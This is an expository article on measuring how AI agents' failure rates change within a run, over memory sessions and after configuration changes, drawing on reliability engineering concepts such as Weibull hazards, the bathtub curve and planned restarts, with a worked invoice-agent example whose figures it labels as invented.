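The preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) models each task as having its own difficulty, which multiplies a hazard whose shape is the same for all tasks. If the single-run curve is a Weibull with a fitted shape of 0.6, the hazard within each task could have any shape from 0.6 upward, including 1 and 2, provided difficulty varies enough between tasks. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, and the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53. Hamilton's fits therefore show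 only that the shape within a task isn't below the fitted value, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

The reasoning gives a lower limit, which is occasionally useful. If Zhao's model holds and the 80% horizon on METR's log-logistic curve is longer than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard must rise within tasks.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs contain information that the single-run curve lacks. Take a task with a constant hazard λ and length t. One run succeeds with probability exp(−λt). If the runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability

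exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−λ × 2t),

which is the chance that a single run would succeed on an equally difficult task of twice the length. This holds for every value of λ, so it also holds for any mixture of tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two one-hour runs of the same task both succeed 64% of the time, which matches the single-run figure at two hours.

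If the hazard within tasks has Weibull shape k, the factor of 2 becomes 2^(1/k). With a rising hazard of shape 2, the chance of succeeding in two runs of the same length equals the chance of succeeding in one run 1.4 times as long. With a falling hazard of shape 0.5, the equivalent single run is 4 times as long. A factor below 2 points to a rising hazard, and a factor above 2 points to a falling one.

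When the hazard rises steeply, most tasks are either well within the agent's ability or well beyond it, so repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way. When the hazard is constant, more tasks fall in between, and the agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's runs of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, with either every run succeeding or every run failing. METR's method assumes that runs are independent given how long the task takes a human, which would make only about 60% of the sets unanimous. Nguyen and Fithian used this result to improve the estimates of time horizons by giving less weight to extra runs of the same task. They didn't examine what happens within a run.

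Zhao applied the two-run test to METR's two public releases of run data, which cover 170 and 228 tasks and share 155 of them. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the falling-hazard side of constant in any of the main analyses. Zhao stresses that this doesn't rule out a falling hazard.

The results went further for the five strongest models in the older release, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table converts Zhao's estimates into the factor described above, using only pairs of runs that METR launched at different times. A constant hazard would give a factor of 2.

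| Model | Length factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

All five intervals lie below 2, which corresponds to a rising hazard. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría in which a different calculation on the same data gives compatible numbers. When four runs of a task must all succeed, the 50% horizon is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

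The results for the newer release are less clear. When Zhao used all the tasks, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models. But METR couldn't obtain valid human timings for 29% of these tasks and used a value supplied by an expert instead. When Zhao kept only the tasks with valid human timings, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. The same was true for the six models that could be tested on the remaining tasks. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from combining the two kinds of task.

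The two-run test depends on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. Shared infrastructure or nearly deterministic outputs would make runs agree for reasons unrelated to the hazard, and so imitate a rising one. Comparing runs from different batches removes only the correlation within a batch. In the older release, the leftover correlation would have to be between 0.57 and 0.77 to explain the result away, which is a lot, but Zhao's check for correlation has little power.
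- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's decisions about which tasks to run again must not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length.
- The single-run curve must really be log-logistic. Zhao tried a more flexible curve, but the intervals were too wide to be informative.
- A task that takes a person two hours must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed any task at two lengths, so nobody can check this with its data.

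Zhao also tested many combinations of model and method without correcting for the number of tests. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results personally.

The last assumption in the list seems the weakest. The table implies shapes between about 2.3 and 4.1. A shape of 4 would mean that the hazard is eight times as high when the agent is twice as far into a task, which is hard to believe of a working agent. Zhao suggests that a task's difficulty for an agent may instead grow faster than the time a person needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian provide some independent support for the idea that human time is an uneven scale of difficulty. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. They conclude that going from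 a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a human minute represents different amounts of difficulty in different parts of the scale, the shape of a hazard per human minute is weak evidence about what happens during a run.

### Experiments that score every step

Some researchers have avoided the problem by giving agents artificial tasks in which a program can mark every step. These studies report two quantities. Step accuracy is the share of all runs that get a given step right, including runs that have already made mistakes. The hazard is the share of runs with no earlier failure that fail at that step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the hazard for judging whole runs, and shows why with ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. At every length beyond a few steps, multiplying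 the step accuracies understated the share of runs that stayed correct, because steps in the same run tended to succeed together.

Step accuracy can also fall over a run while the chance of a first mistake stays constant, if one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such an effect. Each model had a dictionary of words and numbers, and on each turn had to look up a given word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, and the accuracy of individual turns fell as the run went on.

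To find out why, the team replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Larger models were affected as much as small ones, but "thinking" models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, were not affected by earlier errors. Since most current agents use thinking models, the effect may be weaker today than these experiments suggest.

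*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) covers more models and kinds of task. It analyses 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks with up to 32 steps. In three of the tasks, the model receives a series of instructions and must keep account balances, track a variable's value among distractions, or edit a string. In the fourth, ToolQA, the agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time. Six of the models have open weights and range from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. The other three are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Claude-3-Haiku. All nine are small or old by late-2026 standards.

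In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal calls a rising hazard. However, the first error typically came about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recovered from it, so most steps in the last third followed a mistake. The drop is good evidence that agents do worse late in a run, but it doesn't show that an agent that has made no mistakes becomes more likely to make one. Another of Mittal's results favours a constant hazard. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric decline best described how success fell with length, as it would if the chance of failure per step were constant.

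ToolQA is different. If the hazard is constant, the success rate at a given length should be the square of the rate at half that length. For the four models that did best at four links, the table shows the actual success rates, with this prediction in brackets.

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 0.67 (1.00) | 0.27 (0.45) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.87 (1.00) | 0.13 (0.76) |
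| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.93 | 0.67 (0.86) | 0.00 (0.45) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.20 (1.00) | 0.07 (0.04) |

Seven of the eight results are worse than a constant hazard predicts. Every rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per cell. A model with a true success rate of 0.85 would get 15 out of 15 about 9% of the time, so some of the shortfall at eight links could be luck. The fall from 0.87 to 0.13 for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be luck, and tests of this model on chains of up to eight links would have given no warning of it. Mittal also uses an average step reliability to project success on benchmarks with longer tasks, which applies the geometric law well beyond the lengths the study tested.

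Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text in the model's context. Cutting the context down to recent turns and a summary of the state made success fall faster as runs got longer, and giving all the instructions at once barely changed the rate of decline. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline. This seems too strong, because a shorter context also removes information that the agent might need.

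Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard itself and found that it depends on the kind of mistake. In a task resembling the invoice agent's work, a small model, Qwen3-8B, processes 400 records one at a time. For each record, it must write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag the record if it has already seen it. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines and scored each part separately.

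The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps on either machine. The hazard for copying and adding stayed near 0.004 per step. The hazard for spotting duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it, and the result was almost the same on the second machine. Part of the rise came from the test's design, because only late records could repeat one from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model missed many of these. It did no worse late in the run on repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The model also reported new records as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

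The older records made the later steps harder. An invoice agent that checks its context for double billing could have the same problem by the afternoon, while its arithmetic stays as good as it was in the morning. An overall hazard rate would average the two kinds of error.

Serval then added irrelevant text before every record, and the model's count, which had been perfect, failed in all 20 runs on both machines. When Serval put a wrong count in the model's history, the model continued from it in all 20 runs. When Serval also added a reminder of the true count before each record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

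These results suggest how a constant rate of small slips can produce a rising rate of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model in which, at each step, a slip contaminates the run with probability q, the agent recovers with probability r, and a contaminated run fails with probability b. With the paper's example values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 and no recovery, the hazard starts at zero and reaches about 1.1% per step after ten steps and 2.5% after fifty, because a growing share of the surviving runs is contaminated. If the agent has a 50% chance of recovering at each step, the hazard levels off near 0.3%. The paper also notes that most of the evidence for hazards that rise after errors is observational, and that hard tasks may cause both the early errors and the later failures.

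### Lengthening whole tasks

For most agents, no program can check the work step by step, so several research groups have compared success rates on shorter and longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues used 23,392 runs by ten models and concluded that success declines faster than it would under a constant hazard. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so they expected it to complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22%. However, the average over all ten models rose from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, which could not happen under a rising hazard if the tasks were otherwise alike. Each length category contains different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain either result.

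*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how length affects success by lengthening the same tasks. Its benchmark, HORIZON, either inserts extra necessary steps into a task or joins several independent tasks into one. It measures length as the smallest number of actions that could complete the task, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. The study collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell as tasks got longer in all four settings, but the drop came at very different lengths. Agents controlling a robot could fail completely once a task needed three steps in a row, a length that caused web agents no trouble.

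The causes of failure also changed as tasks got longer, with planning errors and forgotten instructions becoming dominant. This matters for the constant-hazard model, which treats a longer task as more exposure to the same risk. A language model classified most of the failures, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on the 40 runs the team checked.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the API-testing company Postman, found the opposite of a rising failure rate. It tested 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same simulated systems, using APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange requests). The models passed the 20-subtask chains 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks. In 77% of the failed runs on the better-validated chains, the agent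 did all the work correctly and then made a mistake in the final answer. The structure of the test probably explains much of the gap, because a chain requires only one final answer, while the product counts the risk of a mistake there 20 times. Successful agents also took shortcuts, making a median of 14 calls on a 20-subtask chain, so the chains weren't 20 times as long as a single subtask.

### Checking a particular agent

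These studies' results differ enough that a company shouldn't assume its own agent's failure rate follows any particular curve during a run. It can start by testing one fixed configuration of the agent on real tasks from its own work that have known answers.

For the invoice agent, the company could collect a few thousand old invoices, block the payments, and have the agent process 160 of them per run, in a different random order each time. The order should be random because in the real mailbox, difficult invoices might tend to arrive in the afternoon, and the hazard would then rise even if running time had no effect. The company should also spread the runs over several days so that a temporary problem at the model's provider doesn't affect all of them.

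Suppose the company makes 200 such runs and stops each one at its first wrong payment. These results are invented.

| Hours into the run | Task-hours | Runs that failed | Hazard per task-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 398 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 2 to 4 | 390 | 6 | 0.015 |
| 4 to 6 | 375 | 9 | 0.024 |
| 6 to 8 | 354 | 12 | 0.034 |

The task-hours shrink because failed runs drop out. The overall MTBF is 1,517/29, or 52 hours, close to the earlier estimate. But 21 of the 29 failures came in the second half of the day. If the hazard were constant, 21 or more would fall there less than 1% of the time.

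The same numbers give a rough estimate of the Weibull shape γ. By four hours 8 of the 200 runs had failed, giving a cumulative hazard of −ln(192/200) = 0.041. By eight hours 29 had failed, giving −ln(171/200) = 0.157. Doubling the run length multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^γ, so 2^γ is about 3.8 and γ is about 1.9. Extending this curve to sixteen hours gives a 55% chance of a run without a wrong payment, compared with 73% under a constant hazard.

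If the true shape is 2, about three quarters of the failures should come in the second half of an eight-hour run. The test needs around 30 failures to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. With only the eight failures in the company's original log, it would usually have missed the difference. At 50 hours per failure, collecting 30 failures takes about 1,500 task-hours, or three days with 20 copies of the agent working in parallel.

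When the work includes several kinds of task, the company can use a discrete-time hazard model, which predicts the chance of failure at each step from the step number and the characteristics of the run. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used one on 84,540 runs of an artificial test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Their equation is

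ln(h_t / (1 − h_t)) = α_t + Xβ,

where h_t is the hazard at step t, α_t is a separate number for each step, and X describes the model and the conditions. The hazard is constant if all the α_t are equal. In their pooled data, about one run in six ended early, and the initial rate of 6.2% was much higher than the average for later steps, which works out at less than 1%. Those figures combine eight models and 64 sets of conditions, so impatient models that gave up at once could account for much of the fall. Putting the type of task into X reduces this problem, but differences that nobody recorded can still cause it. Repeating each task several times helps here too, since the company can then estimate each task's difficulty directly.

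Runs that produce a single result, such as a finished program, don't have a natural failure rate per hour. Zhao recommends cutting such a task at several lengths and repeating each version. For a program, the versions could end with a working design, the first module, and the finished code, each with its own test. If whoever cuts the task also estimates how much work each version contains, the company can check whether the success rate at double the work is the square of the rate at the shorter length. The estimates need to be in the agent's own steps or hours, because estimates in human time would have the same problems as METR's data.

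The company should score each kind of mistake separately, as Serval's results show, and for the same reason it shouldn't stop at the first mistake of any kind. Serval originally gave each answer only one label, so a wrong count hid any copying or addition mistake in the same line, and Serval had to rescore all the runs after an outside review. In some tests, the agent can also continue after a wrong payment, as long as the company leaves the later steps out of the hazard and reports them as a separate error rate.

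A failure rate that stayed constant during 200 eight-hour runs would be weak evidence about the failure rate in sixteen-hour runs. Qwen2.5-72B handled eight links nearly as well as four, but failed almost every time at sixteen.

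## Looking for early failures and wear-out: the bathtub curve

The invoice agent's runs last a day, but the agent may stay in service for years. Engineers usually describe how the failure rate changes over a service life with the bathtub curve, which falls, stays flat and then rises.

*A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues, 2024) describes the curve as the sum of three overlapping distributions. Early failures come mostly from manufacturing faults and become rarer as the faulty units drop out. Chance failures occur at a constant rate, whatever the unit's age. Wear-out failures come from physical change. In a chip, for example, the current slowly pushes metal atoms along the wiring until a wire breaks or touches its neighbour.

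Hard drive failures follow the bathtub curve fairly well. *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2* (Richmond and Roehner, 2015), a paper mainly about human mortality, cites figures for several thousand drives at the storage company Backblaze. About 5% a year failed during the first 18 months, 1.4% a year during the next 18, and 12% a year after that. At these rates, exp(−(1.5 × 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.014 + 1 × 0.12)), or 81%, of the drives should still work after four years, and the actual share was about 80%.

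*The Bathtub Curve and Product Failure Behavior Part Two* (Wilkins, 2002) explains that the curve describes a population of products. For agents, it isn't obvious what that population is.

### Burn-in, spares and scheduled replacement

Each part of the curve calls for a different remedy. The remedy for early failures is burn-in, which means running every new unit for a while before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory. For example, a batch of 1,000 units might include 50 with a defect that gives them a hazard of 0.05 per hour, while the other 950 have a hazard of 0.0001. After 48 hours, about 45 of the defective units and 5 of the sound ones will have failed. The defective share of the remaining units will have fallen from 5% to 0.5%, and the average hazard from 0.0026 to 0.0003 per hour. No unit has improved, as Richmond and Roehner point out for chips. The pooled hazard of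 mixed tasks falls for the same reason.

Burn-in and early replacement don't reduce chance failures, since a new unit is as likely to fail in the next hour as an old one. The operator keeps spares instead. If a workshop expects 3.2 failures a month, six spares give it a better than 95% chance of having enough for the month.

Scheduled replacement helps when parts wear out. The fuel pump from the Weibull example has a 63% chance of failing within 8,000 hours. If the owner fits a new pump at 4,000 hours, the chance of any failure in that time falls to 51%. If the hazard were falling, replacement would make failure more likely, because a new part would be more likely to fail than the one it replaced.

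### Doubts about the curve in hardware

According to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, the US Defense Department commissioned United Airlines in 1974 to report on how airlines planned their maintenance. In the resulting report, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), Nowlan and Heap identified six patterns in how aircraft components fail with age.

| How the chance of failure changes with age | Share of components |
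|---|---|
| High, then low, then high again (bathtub) | 4% |
| Constant or slowly rising, then a marked wear-out phase | 2% |
| Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| Constant throughout | 14% |
| High when new, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% |

Only 11% of the components had a pattern that could justify replacing them at a fixed age. Two other studies, by Broberg in 1973 and the US Navy in 1982, also found the bathtub shape in only 3% or 4% of the equipment they sampled, according to Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. These percentages can't be carried over to agents, but the warning against setting a replacement age before plotting failures against age still applies.

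Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, question the left end of the curve. They conclude that a hazard that falls from age zero is unlikely in practice, and they urge great care in using the hazard function to plan burn-in. The formula h(t) = f(t)/R(t) shows why such a hazard is unlikely. Its slope at age zero is

h′(0) = f′(0) + f(0)²,

so the hazard can fall from the start only if some units fail at the very moment of switching on and the density of failures then drops steeply. If a defect needs any time at all to cause a failure, f(0) is zero and the hazard must rise first. It may peak within hours and then fall, which looks like infant mortality on a chart drawn in months. A burn-in that stopped before the peak would deliver units in a worse state than untested ones.

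### Software ageing and planned restarts

Engineers long held that software doesn't wear out, because running a program doesn't change its code. A program fails when an input reaches a faulty line, so its failure rate depends on its faults and its pattern of use.

A running program can deteriorate even though its code stays the same. It may fail to release memory, leave files open or let rounding errors build up. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), at AT&T Bell Laboratories, called this software ageing in *Software Rejuvenation* and proposed stopping such programs before they fail and restarting them from a clean state. In their model, a program moves from a robust state into one where failure is probable, and only then can it fail. A restart returns it to the robust state. Later researchers supplemented scheduled restarts with ones triggered by a measurement, such as free memory falling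 below a limit.

How often to restart depends on the cost of a restart, c_r, the cost of a failure, c_f, and the Weibull curve. If failures between restarts are rare, a restart every τ hours costs about

(c_r + c_f × (τ/α)^γ) / τ

per hour. For γ above 1 this is lowest at

τ* = α × (c_r / ((γ − 1) × c_f))^(1/γ).

For the version of the invoice agent with shape 2 and a characteristic life of 20 hours, the best interval between restarts is 20 × √(6/150), or 4 hours, if a restart takes the equivalent of 6 minutes of the clerk's time and a wrong payment takes the equivalent of 150 minutes. The expected loss is then 3 minutes per task-hour, compared with 3.75 minutes for one restart a day. With a shape of 1 or less there is no best interval and planned restarts only waste time, so the company has to measure the shape before it schedules them.

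### Three ages of an agent

An agent has at least three ages, and each could have its own curve.

| Age | What resets it | Possible causes of early failures | Possible causes of wear-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps into a run | A restart | Missing login, misread instruction | Full context, uncorrected slips |
| Sessions since deployment | Clearing the memory | Empty memory, unfamiliar suppliers | Lost, crowded-out or outdated notes |
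| Time since the last change of configuration | The next change | Untested prompt, a new model handling old notes | Suppliers, tools and rules that change while the agent doesn't |

A morning restart makes the invoice agent new by the first measure only.

### Steps into a run

Khanal and colleagues measured the share of runs that ended before the agent completed even the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, it rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and for DeepSeek V3 from 2% to 11%. They take this as a sign that one error leads to another, but the longest tasks may just have had harder first subtasks.

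They also looked for sudden collapse late in a run, which they call meltdown. At each step they measured how varied the last five tool calls were, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. A meltdown began at the first step where H exceeded 1.711 bits and was higher than it had been five steps earlier. On the longest tasks this flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, compared with 0 to 4% for the other eight models. The two models also had the best partial-credit scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral into repeated calls and dead ends.

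The measure doesn't fit that explanation well. H is at most 1.52 bits when five calls use three tools, and at most 1.92 when they use four. The alarm therefore needs at least four different tools in five calls, which can happen in ordinary work such as reading a file, searching the web, writing a draft and running a test. An agent that calls one tool over and over scores zero. The harness also stopped any run that repeated an identical call three times within six steps, so it cut off some of the real loops.

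The results don't look much like ageing either. The median onset was step 17 for DeepSeek V3 and step 24 for MiniMax M2.5, in runs that could last 50 steps or more. DeepSeek V3's rate was 10% on medium tasks but 5% on long ones. The longer runs are also different tasks, so the study doesn't follow one agent as it ages.

For flagged runs, Khanal and colleagues recommend saving the work so far and continuing with a fresh context. This is a planned restart triggered by a measurement, and they leave testing it to future work. Another of their results suggests that carrying notes forward can hurt performance. When the harness added a scratchpad to each model's prompt on every turn, no model scored better on the longer tasks. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral Small's fell from 0.71 to 0.58.

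### Sessions since deployment

The evidence for wear-out is better at this age. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark in which an assistant has 50 to 200 dated conversations with a simulated user and updates its memory after each one. A program plants facts in the conversations, such as the user's library membership number, along with look-alikes, such as an uncle's number, and changes some facts repeatedly. In the main experiments, the user states all the lasting facts in the first eight sessions, and the assistant answers the same questions about them at ten checkpoints up to session 50. A simple rule checks each answer against the planted value.

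The study covers about 400 runs, with six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none of them a flagship. Model weights stay fixed throughout, so any decline comes from what the memory holds or how the model uses it. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms and give each its own measure of loss:

- Compression drops details when the system summarizes or rewrites its memory. The loss is the share of facts no longer in memory at session 50.
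- Interference occurs when a fact is still in memory but similar entries crowd it out. The loss is the fall in accuracy on facts that the memory still holds.
- Revision errors occur when a fact has changed and the assistant answers with another version of it. The loss is the share of changed facts that it gets wrong in this way.
- Maintenance losses follow an operation on the agent. In the experiment, a different model takes over the upkeep of the memory at session 30, and the loss is the extra share of stored facts missing at session 50, compared with a paired run without the change.

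The table gives the losses for six of the memory systems with GPT-6 Luna as the model.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | The full record, which the model searches | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| A-Mem | A searchable note for every turn | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| SimpleMem | Short searchable items that the model writes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
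| Self-managed | A notebook that the model edits | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize | One summary, rewritten after every session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating | The latest session in full and a summary of the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

No system did best on every measure. Naive RAG retains every fact, but it returned the old value for more than half of the facts that had changed. An invoice agent with that memory might send a payment to a supplier's former bank account. Consolidating rarely returned an old value, but by session 50 it had lost 97% of the facts that never changed.

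Naive RAG is the clearest case of wear-out. With GPT-6 Luna, its error rate on the fact questions rose from about 1% at session 8 to 38% at session 50. It seldom declined to answer, and with GPT-4o mini it increasingly gave another person's value instead of the correct one.

The compression figures mix early failures with wear-out, because they count both facts that the system never stored and facts that it stored and later dropped. In systems that extract facts from each conversation, most of the lost facts were never stored. Systems that rewrite a summary kept losing facts as the history grew. These failures need different remedies, because clearing or reorganizing old notes can't recover a supplier's details that were never in them.

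GPT-6 Luna's summary of its memory lost a line about the user's favourite skincare brand between sessions 30 and 35. The line had moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93% as the summary grew, and the system cut it off when the summary exceeded its word limit. GPT-4o mini, which was keeping a notebook, deleted 86 notes in a single update after session 24, leaving five. The first loss resembles slow wear, while the second is closer to an accident that could happen in any session.

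A stronger model helps only with the steps it performs itself. With the whole history in its prompt, the assistant answered 8% of the fact questions correctly at session 50 with GPT-4o mini, 94% with GPT-6 Luna and 97% with Claude Haiku 5.5. With Naive RAG, where a search selects what the model reads, the figures were 58%, 62% and 69%.

Even a model with the full history got some questions wrong. In the 200-session version, GPT-6 Luna was asked how many values a fact had taken so far. It was right 92% of the time when there had been six values and 6% of the time when there had been thirty, though with thirty it still gave the current value correctly 83% of the time. If a company wants to know how often a supplier has changed its bank details, which can be a sign of fraud, the software should keep a counter.

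To locate the faulty stage, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions and compared the accuracies:

- A₁ is the accuracy of the system as it normally runs.
- A₂ is the accuracy when a perfect search hands the model every relevant entry in the system's own memory, including the look-alikes.
- A₃ is the accuracy when the model gets the relevant passages of the original conversations, again with the look-alikes.

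The search error is A₂ − A₁, the writing error is A₃ − A₂, and the error in using the evidence is 1 − A₃. They add up to the total error, 1 − A₁.

In one example, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, and another person's app works with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's app at session 50, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank. Three of them answered correctly when given the relevant entries from their own memory, so their search had failed. The other three needed the original conversations, so the problem was in what they had stored. One of these, Mem0, had stored the sentence about StarlingBank without recording whose app it described. A log of wrong answers would not distinguish these two faults, which need different repairs.

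The method depends on knowing the right answer and its source, which is easy for planted facts. An invoice company could do something similar with supplier details already in its accounts.

These losses don't predict how much accuracy an agent would lose in deployment. The conversations are synthetic, and the 50-session histories contain the look-alikes and revisions of 200 sessions, which makes accuracy fall faster per session. The questions are also easier than real work, because each one names the fact needed to answer it. When Zhu and colleagues turned the questions into requests, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist, accuracy fell, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail. Since the first checkpoint comes after session 8, the test can't show whether agents fail more often in their first few sessions.

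Field evidence is weaker. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) followed six agent profiles for 15 days on one company's platform, using a health score from 0 to 100 that combines 20 signals. The score ranged from 53.8 to 93.0, and Liu identified two episodes of degradation. But the company designed the score itself, and the score can't give a hazard rate because it doesn't count failures.

### Time since the last change

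In AgingBench, changing the model at session 30 had no effect on most of the searchable memories but a large effect on some of those that the model rewrites. When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook that GPT-6 Luna had kept, the notebook lost an extra 18% of its stored facts by session 50. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, the notebook kept 21 percentage points more than it would have under GPT-4o mini. The results varied a lot between histories. For Summarize, the average loss after GPT-4o mini took over was 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.50 over 18 histories.

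Upgrading to a newer model can also damage an agent's memory. Consolidating lost an extra 64% of its stored facts when memory upkeep moved from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, which compresses more aggressively in this system. The loss happened during later rewrites, so a check on the day of the upgrade would have found the memory intact. The experiment kept the same model for answering questions. A real upgrade usually changes both models, and the new answering model may also misunderstand notes it didn't write.

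Late in a configuration's life, an agent can get worse because the world around it changes, for example when suppliers redesign their invoices, the accounting software gets a new version, or a tax rate changes. Mishra and colleagues call the average time this takes the mean time to data drift. This decline differs from wear because an identical new copy of the agent would fail just as often. Restarting the agent or clearing its memory wouldn't help, and only a new configuration would.

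### What copies, resets and swaps do to the curve

Burn-in helps only when some units in a batch are worse than others. A thousand copies of one agent configuration share the same weights, prompts and tools, so if one has a flaw that makes it misread credit notes, they all do. Running the copies for two days and discarding those that fail would remove the ones that happened to show the flaw and leave it in the rest. A trial period is still useful for finding and fixing faults, and reliability growth models can be used to assess whether the fixes work.

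Copies of an agent become different once they keep their own memories. If ten branches of a company each run a copy of the same invoice agent for a year, one copy may have stored a wrong bank account that the others haven't. The copies then include good and bad units, so it makes sense to screen them by checking each one's memory against the supplier records.

Unlike a worn part, an agent can return to an earlier state in seconds. Clearing the memory of an assistant like Naive RAG would remove the similar entries that crowd out the right answer, but it would also remove every fact the assistant is supposed to know, so early failures would replace wear-out. Restoring a copy of the memory saved before the decline would be better, if the company can tell when the decline began.

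Changing an agent's model starts a new curve for the configuration but does not reset the age of its memory. A single chart of failures against months in service would combine several curves, and a bathtub shape might only reflect when the team made its changes.

### Plotting failures against each age

To separate the curves, the company should record three ages for every failure: task-hours into the run, task-hours since the memory was last empty, and task-hours since the last configuration change. It also needs the exposure at each age. For the memory and configuration ages, it can then plot the cumulative number of failures against exposure. A straight line means a constant failure intensity, a line that starts steep and flattens suggests early failures, and a line that steepens suggests wear-out. For the age within a run, the hazard table from the previous section shows the same patterns.

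The figures below are invented. Over 24 weeks, the agent works 960 task-hours and makes 24 wrong payments. The company launches it in week 1 and changes the prompt at the start of weeks 9 and 17.

| Age | Younger part | Failures per task-hour | Older part | Failures per task-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the run | First 4 hours: 7 failures in 528 hours | 0.013 | After 4 hours: 17 in 432 hours | 0.039 |
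| Since deployment | Weeks 1 to 12: 13 failures in 480 hours | 0.027 | Weeks 13 to 24: 11 in 480 hours | 0.023 |
| Since the last change | First 2 weeks: 12 failures in 240 hours | 0.050 | Later: 12 in 720 hours | 0.017 |

(The first four hours of a run have more exposure because the clerk starts a fresh run after each failure.)

Failures seem to cluster late in the run and soon after a configuration change. If the failure rate didn't depend on the configuration's age, 12 or more of the 24 failures would fall in the two weeks after a change less than 1% of the time. The clustering late in the run would have about a 1% chance if the rate didn't depend on the run's age. The failure rate since deployment looks almost level, but with so few failures, the rate in the second half could be anywhere from a third to twice the rate in the first half.

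The timing of launches and prompt changes also explains the small drop in failures since deployment. Two of the three fell in the first half and one in the second. With 0.050 failures per hour in the two weeks after a change and 0.017 at other times, the company should expect about 13 failures in the first half and 11 in the second, which matches what it saw. If it had plotted failures only against months since launch, it might have concluded that the agent was becoming more reliable over time.

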